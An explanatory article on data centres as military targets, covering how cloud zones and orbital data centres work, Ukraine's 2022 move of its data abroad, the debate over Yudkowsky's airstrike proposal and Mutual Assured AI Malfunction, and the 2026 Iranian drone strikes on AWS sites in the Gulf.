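# Data centres as military targets, on the ground and in orbit

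## What data centres are, on the ground and in orbit

Data centres are buildings full of computers that store data and run software for banks, hospitals, governments and AI companies. In 2026, armed forces attacked them from the air in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia. In an October interview with Euronews, *Data centres are the new front line* (2026), Mehdi Paryavi, a UN adviser and founder of the think tank International Data Center Authority, warned that they had become prime military targets. The same month, experts told Bloomberg that attacks on the AI data centres companies plan to put in orbit could leave debris that makes important regions of space unusable.

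### What a data centre contains

The computers in a data centre are servers, which have no screens or keyboards, sit in tall racks and answer requests arriving over a network. GAO's *Data Centers in Space* (2026), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, lists data storage systems and network equipment as the other main contents. The rest of the plant keeps this equipment running. Electricity comes from the grid, usually through a nearby substation, and transformers lower its voltage. If the grid supply fails, batteries provide power until diesel generators start. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so fans, chillers or pipes of liquid carry it out of the building. Servers that lose their cooling soon switch themselves off. Fibre-optic cables connect the site to the internet, and if they fail, nobody outside can use the servers, even if the servers still work.

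More than 12,000 data centres operate in 179 countries, according to *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), a post by CEOBS, a British charity that studies the environmental effects of war. *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space* (O'Callaghan, 2026) puts their total consumption in 2024 at 415 terawatt hours, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. These figures imply an average draw of roughly 4 megawatts per site, enough for several thousand homes, though individual sites vary enormously.

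A data centre has historically covered about 100,000 square feet (9,300 square metres), a third more than a football pitch. That figure comes from *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published in October 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. By contrast, the Stargate UAE campus was first planned to cover ten square miles (26 square kilometres), and is now reportedly under review. The comparison is loose because the first figure is for a building and the second is for land with room for many buildings.

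Much of this capacity serves the cloud, in which a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google owns the machines and rents out computing and storage to customers ranging from ministries to small shops. An AI data centre is a facility built mainly to train or run AI models on large numbers of specialised chips. These are usually GPUs, processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. Training a large model uses thousands of them together for weeks or months, and because the chips constantly exchange results, they normally sit close together. Running a trained model is easier to spread across many sites. *EU Plans for AI (Giga)factories* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes the European Union's "AI factories" as large sites with up to 25,000 advanced chips each. If each chip draws around a kilowatt, 25,000 of them would need about 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

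If an attack shuts down a cloud site, people may find within minutes that they cannot pay for things or open their email. The public may not notice the loss of a training site, but its owner loses time and very expensive hardware. Engineers save copies of a half-trained model at intervals, so training can resume on other machines if a copy survives elsewhere. Some sites do both cloud and training work. The Council on Foreign Relations gives the example of two sites that Ukraine struck in October 2026, both belonging to Yandex, the internet company sometimes called Russia's Google.

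Paryavi estimates that a single facility can cost $25 billion and take years to complete (Kitson, 2026, *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets*). Paryavi was talking about the European Commission's planned AI "gigafactories", the bigger successors to the AI factories, and arguing that Europe should build more slowly. The figure is therefore probably at the top of the range, and an ordinary cloud building must cost far less.

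"Years" is also a vague estimate of how long a data centre takes to build, and construction may not be the slowest part. *Europe is hungry for AI data centres* (Hajdari, 2026) describes decade-long queues for a connection to the electricity grid. A new site has to join the queue, but a bombed one might not if it keeps its connection and the substation still stands. Its owner could still have trouble replacing the chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, for example, expects that Russia will not easily replace the US-designed Nvidia chips in Yandex's supercomputers.

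### Cloud regions and availability zones

Large cloud companies group their data centres by area into cloud regions, each of which customers see as a single location. The companies divide each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power and networking, so that one zone can fail without taking down the others. *Regions and Availability Zones*, a page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lists 123 zones in 39 regions. Every AWS region has at least three zones, many kilometres apart but all within 100 km of each other.

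The speed of light sets the upper limit on the distance between zones. When a bank records a payment in one zone, it wants a copy in a second zone before it tells the customer that the payment went through. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a return trip over 100 km adds one millisecond, which nobody notices. Over 2,000 km the return trip takes 20 milliseconds, and a single payment may need many such trips.

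A bank might run its software in an AWS region with three zones, A, B and C. If everything is in zone A, a fire there stops the bank's app even when B and C are undamaged, and AWS warns its customers of this. If the bank instead runs a third of its work in each zone and keeps its records in all three, its traffic moves to B and C after a fire in A, and customers may hardly notice. This only works if B and C have enough spare capacity. If each zone was running at two-thirds of its capacity before the fire, B and C will now be full. If each was running at 80%, they cannot take on a sixth of the bank's work. If B fails too, C has to carry everything. If all three fail, the bank needs a second region where it has already stored copies, because AWS does not automatically copy data between regions.

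The arrangement protects well against accidents. AWS's *Availability Zones* lists the events that should not strike two zones at once: failures of power or water, cut fibre, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. If each zone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together on one day in a billion. That calculation does not hold in war, because an enemy can choose to attack all three. The distance between zones, less than 100 km, also does not protect them from drones that can fly several times as far.

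Losing a service is also different from losing data. Engineers use "availability" for whether customers can reach their data now and "durability" for whether the data still exist. A power failure makes data unreachable until the power returns, but a fire that destroys the drives holding the only copy loses the data permanently. AWS designs S3, its main storage service, for a durability of 99.999999999%. Last Week in AWS, a commentator's blog, quotes Amazon as saying this means a customer with ten million stored objects should expect to lose one every 10,000 years.

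Durability of that order depends on keeping copies, and customers decide how far apart those copies are. Most of the S3 storage options described in AWS's *Data protection in Amazon S3* keep copies in at least three zones, but customers can choose a single zone for lower costs or faster access. They can then lose their data if that zone is destroyed. Some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf lost data this way in 2026. Six months after Iranian drones hit its facilities there, AWS concluded that it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of them, the Council on Foreign Relations reported.

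### Three features that make a ground facility vulnerable

According to the same Council on Foreign Relations analysis, data centres are exposed to attack because they are large, their locations are fixed and their systems are integrated. A large site is hard to conceal and expensive to defend, since air defences have to cover all of it. But size also offers some protection, because a single small drone is unlikely to destroy a campus of many buildings, and the operator may be able to keep the undamaged halls running.

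Most data centres stand above ground, and their owners cannot move them when a threat appears. The analysis contrasts them with the B-1 bombers that the United States flew out of Britain in October 2026. Owners are also limited in where they can build, because a site needs a strong grid connection and good fibre links.

A data centre's systems depend on each other, so damage to one can stop all the rest. AWS told its customers that the March strikes had damaged its buildings and disrupted the power supply, and that the fire suppression systems had then caused water damage. When a bank, a taxi app and a hospital all rent machines at the same site, an outage there affects all three.

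Refineries and power stations share these weaknesses because they are also large, immobile and full of parts that depend on each other. Unlike the owners of those plants, data centre owners can copy the most valuable contents to another country in advance, at modest cost. The chips are as hard to move as a power station's turbine once the site is under attack, so copying helps a cloud customer more than the owner of an AI data centre.

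### Low Earth orbit and the orbital data centre

Low Earth orbit is the region of space up to about 2,000 km above the ground. More than 13,000 satellites now circle there, according to *A Single Nuclear Explosion in Orbit Could Disable 99% of Satellites* (Dockrill, 2026). People rely on them for weather forecasts, telephone and data links, and internet access. Most proposals for orbital data centres use low orbits because, according to GAO, communication with the Earth is faster than from higher orbits and satellites cost less to launch there.

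Satellites in this region have to move at about 7.5 km per second to stay in a circular orbit. Gravity at a height of 700 km is still about 80% as strong as on the ground, so a satellite there is always falling, but it also moves sideways fast enough that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it at the same rate. In one second it falls about 4 metres. Its orbit has a radius of about 7,070 km, measured from the centre of the Earth, and a circle of that size drops by 4 metres over a distance of 7.5 km, so the satellite has to cover 7.5 km in that second. The speed of a circular orbit is v = √(GM/r), where r is the radius of the orbit and GM, the gravitational constant times the mass of the Earth, is about 398,600 km³/s². The satellite's mass doesn't affect its speed, so a loose bolt and a ten-tonne spacecraft at the same height travel equally fast. Across low Earth orbit, the speed varies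 only from about 7.8 km per second at the bottom to 6.9 at the top.

A sun-synchronous orbit is a low orbit that passes close to both poles and keeps a constant angle to the Sun. It is possible because the Earth bulges at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly turns the plane of the orbit, which would otherwise stay fixed relative to the stars. If the orbit is tilted at about 98 degrees to the equator, the plane turns just under one degree a day, the same rate at which the Earth travels round the Sun. If an operator lines the orbit up with the boundary between day and night, the satellite stays in almost continuous sunlight. Fortune (2025) reported that Google has chosen a sun-synchronous orbit for its own project. Each height requires a particular tilt, so operators who want this steady light have to share a fairly narrow set of orbits.

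An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a group of linked satellites, that does the computing work of a data centre. Small ones exist already. Starcloud-1, which O'Callaghan describes as the size of a small fridge, reached orbit in November 2025 carrying an advanced Nvidia chip. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) says the main argument for building larger ones is the cost of energy, because solar panels in the right orbits receive stronger and steadier sunlight than panels on the ground.

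Data centres are hard to cool in orbit, even though space is cold, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can only radiate it. A panel at 30 °C gives off a little under half a kilowatt per square metre from each face. At that rate, the 25 megawatts of a European AI factory would need some 26,000 square metres of two-sided panel, nearly four football pitches, even if no sunlight fell on it. GAO calls cooling at such a scale unproven, and the solar arrays would have to be larger than any that had flown by April 2026. Some companies propose to split the work among thousands of satellites instead. Karen Howard of GAO told Giella (2026), in *Data centers in space*, that orbital facilities able to replace large ones on the ground would probably arrive in the mid-2030s.

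## Before 2026: strikes in Ukraine and the idea of attacking AI data centres

Data centres were seen as targets before the strikes of 2026. In 2022 Russia attacked Ukrainian government servers during its invasion, and Ukraine copied its records to other countries. Separately, from 2023, AI researchers and defence analysts debated whether states should threaten to destroy data centres to stop anyone from building an AI that nobody could control or resist.

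### Ukraine moves its records abroad

Until early 2022, Ukrainian law prohibited government bodies from keeping data in the public cloud. A week before the invasion, all the government's systems still ran on servers in its own buildings, according to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (June 2022). Russia invaded on 24 February, and the early targets of its cruise missiles included a government data centre. Microsoft mentioned only one site, which it did not name, but later accounts, including the one from CEOBS, mention several. Russia also attacked the government's networks with "wipers", malicious programs that erase a computer's disks.

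Ukraine's parliament had voted on 17 February to let government data move to the cloud. The Kyiv Independent, in *Zelensky signs law on cloud services*, reported that President Volodymyr Zelensky had signed the law, citing an official announcement dated 16 March. Two days later, in *Ukraine strengthens its cybersecurity under the martial law* (2022), the parliament announced a further law, No. 7152, which let state bodies use cloud servers abroad, including for public registers. BRDO, the Ukrainian policy institute that drafted the law with the digital ministry, explained that backup copies could also be kept abroad and that state bodies could not use providers in occupied territory.

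The move began before the legal work was finished. On the day of the invasion, AWS staff met Ukrainian officials for lunch at the embassy in London, and together they listed on paper the applications to save. AWS then sent three "Snowballs", rugged storage boxes, from Dublin to Poland, and Ukrainian officials took them overland to Kyiv. AWS told The Stack, a technology news site, that the boxes were in Ukraine within 48 hours of the lunch. Officials could then copy data onto them straight from the government's servers.

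Boxes made sense because there was so much data. Amazon eventually counted more than 10 petabytes, or 10 million gigabytes, which would take about two and a half years to send over a line carrying one gigabit per second. The data came from 27 ministries, 18 universities, dozens of companies and an online school serving hundreds of thousands of displaced children, according to Ukrinform's *Amazon helps Ukraine move 10 petabytes of data to cloud*. Microsoft reported that it had helped 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned enterprises, and valued its free technology services at $107 million. The two companies' figures probably overlap, since a ministry can use both clouds.

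Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* explains that the old rule had also applied to some private companies. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, ran on two data centres of its own. Once the central bank agreed, PrivatBank moved all its applications and 4 petabytes of data in about two months, according to AWS's *PrivatBank Case Study*.

Land records mattered because an occupier might give people's property to others. Liam Maxwell, who ran AWS's work with governments, told the Los Angeles Times that invaders had been giving other people's land to their friends since William the Conqueror (*Out of a war zone and into the cloud*, 2022). The newspaper also cited a report that people in occupied Mariupol who had lost their homes were moving into the homes of residents who had fled. A copy of the land register in another country preserves the evidence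 of who owned those homes, whatever happens to the original.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, told an AWS conference that autumn that "Russian missiles can't destroy the cloud", as Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022) reported. Microsoft drew a similar lesson for other governments, some of which had been gathering their data in "sovereign" data centres at home. Microsoft thought this had some appeal in peacetime, but argued that in a war a government needs to be able to move its data out of the country quickly and keep working with them from there.

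Both companies sell cloud services, so they had an interest in that conclusion, but the basic point about keeping copies elsewhere is sound. Microsoft also credited the move with limiting the effect of Russia's attacks. The transfer took weeks, so how much it helped against the early missile strike depends on how much data had been moved by then.

Fedorov's line is not literally true, because a missile can destroy a cloud company's building as easily as a ministry's. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, which Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026) calls the first deliberate wartime attack on commercial data centres. Ukraine's data were safe because the new servers were in European countries that Russia was not bombing. Dispersal also depends on the links between the home and host countries, and it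 does not protect the servers left behind.

In February 2025 Ukraine's government extended the emergency arrangement with a resolution that lets state registers stay in foreign data centres after the war (dev.ua, *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*). In 2026 it sent parliament a bill to update the rules for cloud and data centre services (sud.ua, *Cloud services and data centers await new operating rules*).

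### Yudkowsky's proposal for a ban backed by airstrikes

The proposal to attack data centres because of the AI inside them came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a Californian non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades. In March 2023 Yudkowsky published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* in TIME. He believed that if anyone built an AI much smarter than humans with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth would die.

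Yudkowsky called for governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and all large training runs. He wanted them to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and to keep lowering the cap as better algorithms let people do more with less. Governments and armed forces would get no exemption, and every GPU sold would be tracked.

He thought a ban like this would fail if one country ignored it, since an AI built there would kill everyone else too, so he wanted it enforced even against countries that had never signed. If intelligence showed that such a country was building a GPU cluster, the others should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was what it took to prevent large training runs.

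The whole argument depends on the first belief. A nuclear war would leave survivors, and Yudkowsky expected a hostile superhuman AI to leave none, so he thought it made sense to risk nuclear war to stop a training run. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a thousand would find that reckless. Yudkowsky did not want any country to gain an advantage over others this way, and he asked governments to frame nothing as a conflict between national interests.

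### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Two years later, a second proposal was based on national interests. In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expected rival states to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects even without a treaty, and thought governments could turn this into a form of deterrence, which they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

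Suppose the United States is close to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in nearly every field. If the United States keeps control of the system, it may soon have weapons China cannot match, and perhaps a way to disable China's nuclear forces. If it loses control, the system itself threatens China. China's survival is in danger in both cases, so it would rather wreck the project than wait. American leaders can foresee this, which gives them less reason to start the project. The same reasoning applies with the countries swapped.

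The danger is greatest when AI systems take over AI research completely, which the three authors call an "intelligence recursion". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a country six months behind would lag by what now takes five years of research.

States would apply pressure in stages, starting with spying, which they do anyway. Next would come covert sabotage of training runs, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres and their power supply. The last stage would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), gives two reasons for escalating gradually. The rival gets chances to back down, and the attacker finds out whether milder measures are enough.

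Abecassis also lists what any such threat needs to deter, drawing on the work of Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND. The rival must have to cross some line to reach its goal, and the threatening state must be able to announce that line and see when the rival crosses it. The threatening state also needs the means and the will to strike. The rival's expected loss must be larger than its expected gain, and its leaders must care about both. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds measures to keep the arrangement stable, such as inspections, talks about where the lines are, and putting AI data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

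The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but the two work differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worth it. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D the damage if it does not, and I the cost of striking. The strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

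V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is more than about 12. With a 10% chance, the prize must be more than 910. Missiles hidden in submarines keep the chance of success low, so neither side has a reason to strike first.

An AI race has no equivalent of the submarines. According to the same paper, the first country to build an AI that it controls dominates the others completely, and they can no longer hit back, so any strike has to come before that point. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference. They describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks this reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because the Cold War stayed cold when neither side could gain by striking first.

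### When to strike, and on what evidence

In April 2025, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney pointed out that it is hard to say which advance in AI would justify an attack (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*). The other side can detect a missile launch, but AI progresses in small steps. They called this a "salami slicing" problem, because if the United States moves towards superintelligence gradually, China never sees a single step that is worth a war.

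Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that the final stage might take only days or weeks. Laboratories also hand their research over to AI gradually. Training a model to program better usually makes it better at AI research too, even if nobody intended that, and its developers can improve it further after training. A foreign government would have to follow all of this from outside. It could demand inspections under threat of sabotage, but Abecassis thinks this is circular, because without inspections the government can't tell when to carry out the threat.

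In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give a recursion months or years to reach superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. For example, American generals have indicated that a severe enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how severe it would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if all other communication fails, the first mild sabotage will show the other side that it has gone too far.

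The example of the generals supports their argument less than they suggest. The threshold in that example is vague, but everyone notices when the power goes out, whereas a company can automate research inside its data centre for months without anyone outside being sure of it.

Jason Ross Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes the possible mistakes. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that it was racing ahead, and trigger sabotage. They might also miss a real advance. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. R1 had needed much less infrastructure than leading American models, so counting chips and buildings would have given little warning. Arnold also describes how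 each side could be tempted to strike first because it suspects that the other, fearing an attack itself, is about to strike.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier reply to MAIM. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, they predicted "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that misreading is dangerous but blame the race for superintelligence. Without MAIM, they argue, states would face the same poor evidence with no agreed steps between doing nothing and going to war. That is a fair answer to the claim that dropping MAIM would remove the danger, but it means that the benefit of MAIM depends heavily on having inspections and regular talks in place before the first crisis. They expect the fear of sabotage to push governments into accepting inspections, but it could just as well push them into hiding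 more.

### Whether a strike would stop the project

A government might judge the moment correctly and still fail to stop its rival. The three RAND analysts doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild a data centre or move the training run to another one. It might also spread the work over many sites or put it underground.

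Abecassis also considers milder methods. If saboteurs corrupt a training run, its engineers can go back to the last good copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, teams playing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. Abecassis concedes this is a small sample.

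The threat of delay may be too weak to deter leaders who expect a very large payoff from superintelligence. If they think it is worth a hundred times what the project costs, a 5% chance of success still gives them an expected return of five times their money. By that calculation, sabotage would have to push the chance below 1% to make the project not worth pursuing. Abecassis notes that real governments are often more cautious and might not risk a huge investment on such odds.

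Hendrycks and Khoja answer that leading AI projects are easy to sabotage for now. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Protecting the data centres would take years and divert money from research, so even trying to escape MAIM would slow a project down. A rival that fortified its sites and refused to talk would also reveal its intentions. They add that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project entirely, if it steers the rival away from the riskiest methods.

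A defender of MAIM who commented under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that, once data centres are better protected, states might agree to keep their computing concentrated in a few places so that each stays exposed to the other. If they don't, projects could become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that rivals could then threaten them only with missiles, with no milder options to try first.

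By contrast, Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody thinks a first strike would work, and that it promise not to strike China's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first and does not try to restrict the pace of AI. The disagreement is partly about how fast AI will advance. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many steps, so there would be no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. Well-protected data centres are reassuring if he is right, but if Hendrycks is right about a recursion, a state would build them before making a bid for dominance.

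### Whether it would stop at a data centre

A country that loses a data centre to an attack may retaliate. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on American soil would probably be worse. Chinese leaders might therefore decide that they would rather risk American domination than a nuclear war. The threat of retaliation would then deter them from attacking, and the American AI project would continue.

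Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state trying to dominate everyone through AI is the aggressor, and that sabotage is self-defence. They argue that public opinion would adapt, as it did to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about public opinion, but whether a strike leads to escalation depends on how the attacked country sees it, and that country would think it had been attacked for running a data centre.

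In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (December 2025), Delaney estimated how likely the whole argument was to hold. Delaney gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, there was a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one person's guesses, and changing any of them changes the result a lot, but Delaney co-wrote one of the main critiques and evidently did not think the idea far-fetched.

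Governments have not adopted MAIM as a doctrine. As late as July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) called the lack of a clear deterrence strategy for AI a significant gap in American policy. It recommended that the United States commit to specific responses to attacks on AI infrastructure, such as economic sanctions. Academics are still debating MAIM. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), from October, cites both sides and warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

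### How these proposals differ from the strikes of 2026

In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney could still call firing missiles at data centres unacceptable. Eleven months later, Iran did something close to it. This weakens one of the objections to MAIM, that it would violate norms, but only somewhat, because Iran was not attacking a nuclear power's territory.

The purpose was also different. Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centres in wars that were already going on, and the effects were immediate. The Iranian strikes, for example, interrupted banking and payments, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Yudkowsky's proposal and MAIM concerned an AI that did not exist yet. Both called for governments to make the threat in peacetime, and if it worked, nobody would have to bomb anything. They also covered a narrower set of targets. An ordinary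 cloud site that runs a bank's app would not interest someone trying to stop superintelligence, and *Superintelligence Strategy* says that states should learn to tell such sites apart from dangerous projects so that they can leave the ordinary sites alone.

An attack meant to hurt a country at war can also set back its AI if the site does both cloud and AI work, as the two Yandex sites do. Delaney expects these two aims to become even harder to tell apart if the United States and China fight over Taiwan. During such a war, attacks on AI data centres in either country would seem much less outlandish than in peacetime.

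## March 2026: drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. Within two days its drones had knocked out two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The two countries have separate AWS cloud regions. Bahrain's opened in 2019 and the UAE's in 2022, according to Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

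### The strikes of 1 and 2 March

The first site, in Dubai, went down at about 16:30 local time on Sunday 1 March, according to MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026). AWS told customers that "objects" had struck the building and started a fire. The Stack reported that the fire department then shut off the mains power and the generators. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*, an analysis from April, puts the strikes before dawn, probably because AWS gave the time as 4:30 a.m., meaning Pacific time.

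The next morning two more sites failed at almost the same time. AWS began looking into faults in Bahrain at 9:56 Dubai time and into new faults in the UAE three minutes later, according to copies of its updates kept by the outage trackers Pingoru (*Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026) and IsDown (*Increased Error Rates*, 2026). By 10:46 AWS had confirmed that a second UAE zone was without power. Several accounts, including Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, date all three strikes to 1 March. AWS's updates fit 2 March better for the second and third sites, though they record faults rather than strikes, and AWS may have noticed the faults late.

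For a day and a half, AWS mentioned only objects and "a localized power issue". It then confirmed that drones had hit both UAE buildings directly and that another had come down close to the Bahrain site. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* identifies the drones in the UAE as Shahed 136s, cheap propeller-driven aircraft that fly into their target and explode. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain building.

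Almost everything known about the damage comes from AWS. The UAE government's statements are a poor way to check AWS's account, because the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that officials repeatedly played down the effects of Iranian drone strikes, as DW reported. AWS also had a reason to play down the damage, to protect its reputation, but its customers could see which services had stopped.

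### From a fire to an outage

AWS reported damage to the buildings' structure and power supply and, in some cases, further damage from the water used to put out the fires. The fire department shut down the generators at the Dubai site, presumably because spraying water around live electrical equipment is dangerous. The site then could not keep running on backup power.

After the fires were out, AWS had to repair the power supply and cooling, coordinate with local authorities and make sure its staff would be safe before it could switch everything back on. It also planned to check the condition of the stored data. Even servers untouched by the drones or the water therefore stayed off. On the morning of 2 March AWS expected the recovery to take several hours, and by that evening it expected at least a day. At the end of April it warned that recovery would take several months, according to Khaleej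 Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*.

The main AWS services to fail in the UAE were EC2 (virtual server rental), S3 (storage) and DynamoDB (a database). Many other AWS products depend on S3 and DynamoDB, so they failed too, including Lambda, which runs short programs on request, and RDS, which manages other kinds of database. AWS therefore concentrated on restoring S3 and DynamoDB first.

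While AWS was telling customers to move elsewhere, they also had trouble opening the web console they use to control their machines. On 6 March AWS acknowledged that its backup tools were still not working properly for such moves, according to *Major Service Disruption* (2026), the incident log of Securiti, a data privacy company whose own UAE services were down.

The outage disrupted consumer apps. The business news service EnterpriseAM reported that the ride-hailing company Careem, the food delivery company Talabat and the trading app Sarwa had problems but soon recovered, while Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and call centre were still down at the time. EnterpriseAM also lost its own website. It moved to another AWS region and restored the missing data by hand from its local systems.

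By 3 March customers could save new files to S3 in the UAE and read them back, but AWS could not make all the older files available until it had repaired the buildings. It also suspended the automatic deletion of old backups where it could, since a backup due for deletion might be the only copy left. Two weeks later it was still limiting use of S3. At the end of April, 37 AWS services in the UAE were still disrupted, and AWS had stopped billing customers there.

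### Why losing two zones defeated the design

In Bahrain, the system of availability zones worked as intended in March. One zone lost power, and AWS moved most of the traffic to the others, which kept running. In the UAE, AWS had designed its storage service, S3, to survive the complete loss of one zone, and it ran normally for about the first 17 hours, until a second zone failed.

A simplified example shows why losing a second zone is so much worse than losing the first. A storage system could split a file into two halves, A and B, and store A in the first zone and B in the second. The third zone would hold C, a string of bits recording whether A and B match at each position. Any two pieces are enough to work out the third, so the file survives the loss of one zone. The three pieces together take up one and a half times the file's original size, compared with three times for three full copies.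 If two zones fail, nobody can rebuild the file from the remaining piece. S3's real method is more elaborate, but the trouble with older files suggests it works similarly, because if every zone had held a full copy, the working zone would still have had one.

The third zone could not take over the region's computing either. Servers already running there were mostly unaffected, but customers could not start new ones for a time. AWS then limited new launches while it rebuilt capacity.

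The design assumes that zones fail separately. As an illustration with invented odds, suppose each of three zones has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent. If p is the chance for one zone, the chance that at least two fail in the same year is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 in a million. The first term covers the three possible pairs, and the second covers the loss of all three. Now suppose an enemy attacks the region and has a 50% chance of hitting each zone. With p = 0.5, the same formula gives 0.375 + 0.125, or 50%.

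The second result assumes that an attack happens. Suppose instead that the chance of an attack in any year is only 1%. Each zone then has a 0.5% yearly risk of being hit, five times its risk of an accident. The yearly risk of losing at least two zones to an attack is also 0.5%, but that is about 1,700 times the risk of losing at least two to accidents. This risk rises so much more because a single attack can hit several zones.

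A copy in a second region helps only if that region is out of the attacker's reach. Iran hit the UAE and Bahrain regions within a day of each other, so a UAE company that kept its backups in Bahrain had both its main region and its backup region attacked. AWS advised customers in both countries to move to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific.

### What Amazon could not restore

In April the Bahrain region also lost a second zone, which took the whole region offline, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). The Financial Times had reported a drone strike on an Amazon data centre there on 1 April. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported that Amazon would not comment on any specific strike. By 6 May MongoDB, which runs its customers' databases on AWS, was warning that nobody could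 currently recover data stored only in Bahrain (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026).

On 15 September AWS announced that some customer data was permanently lost. In the UAE, this was data stored only in the Dubai zone, the first to go down. In Bahrain, it was all data stored only in that region. Customers who had followed the usual advice and spread their data over several zones in Bahrain could still have lost all of it. AWS wrote, in a notice that Sentivel copied, that the damage there was more than its multi-zone services could withstand. The Council on Foreign Relations described the loss as data held only at two of the damaged sites, which understates what was lost in Bahrain.

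AWS was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones, according to its notice on StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*. One of them had been running normally in March, and MongoDB still counted only two badly damaged zones in May, so that zone's problems apparently began later.

AWS said most customers had recovered elsewhere by September, either by restoring backups or by copying data they could still reach. Most customers in Bahrain had moved out before the second zone failed. AWS's notices do not give the number of customers who lost data, and those who had not recovered could include some large ones. AWS said it was replacing equipment in the UAE but gave no date for reopening, and it promised its next report on Bahrain for early 2027.

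### Iran's reasons for attacking Amazon

Iranian state television said the attack was meant to draw attention to how such sites helped Iran's enemies fight and spy (The Intercept, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

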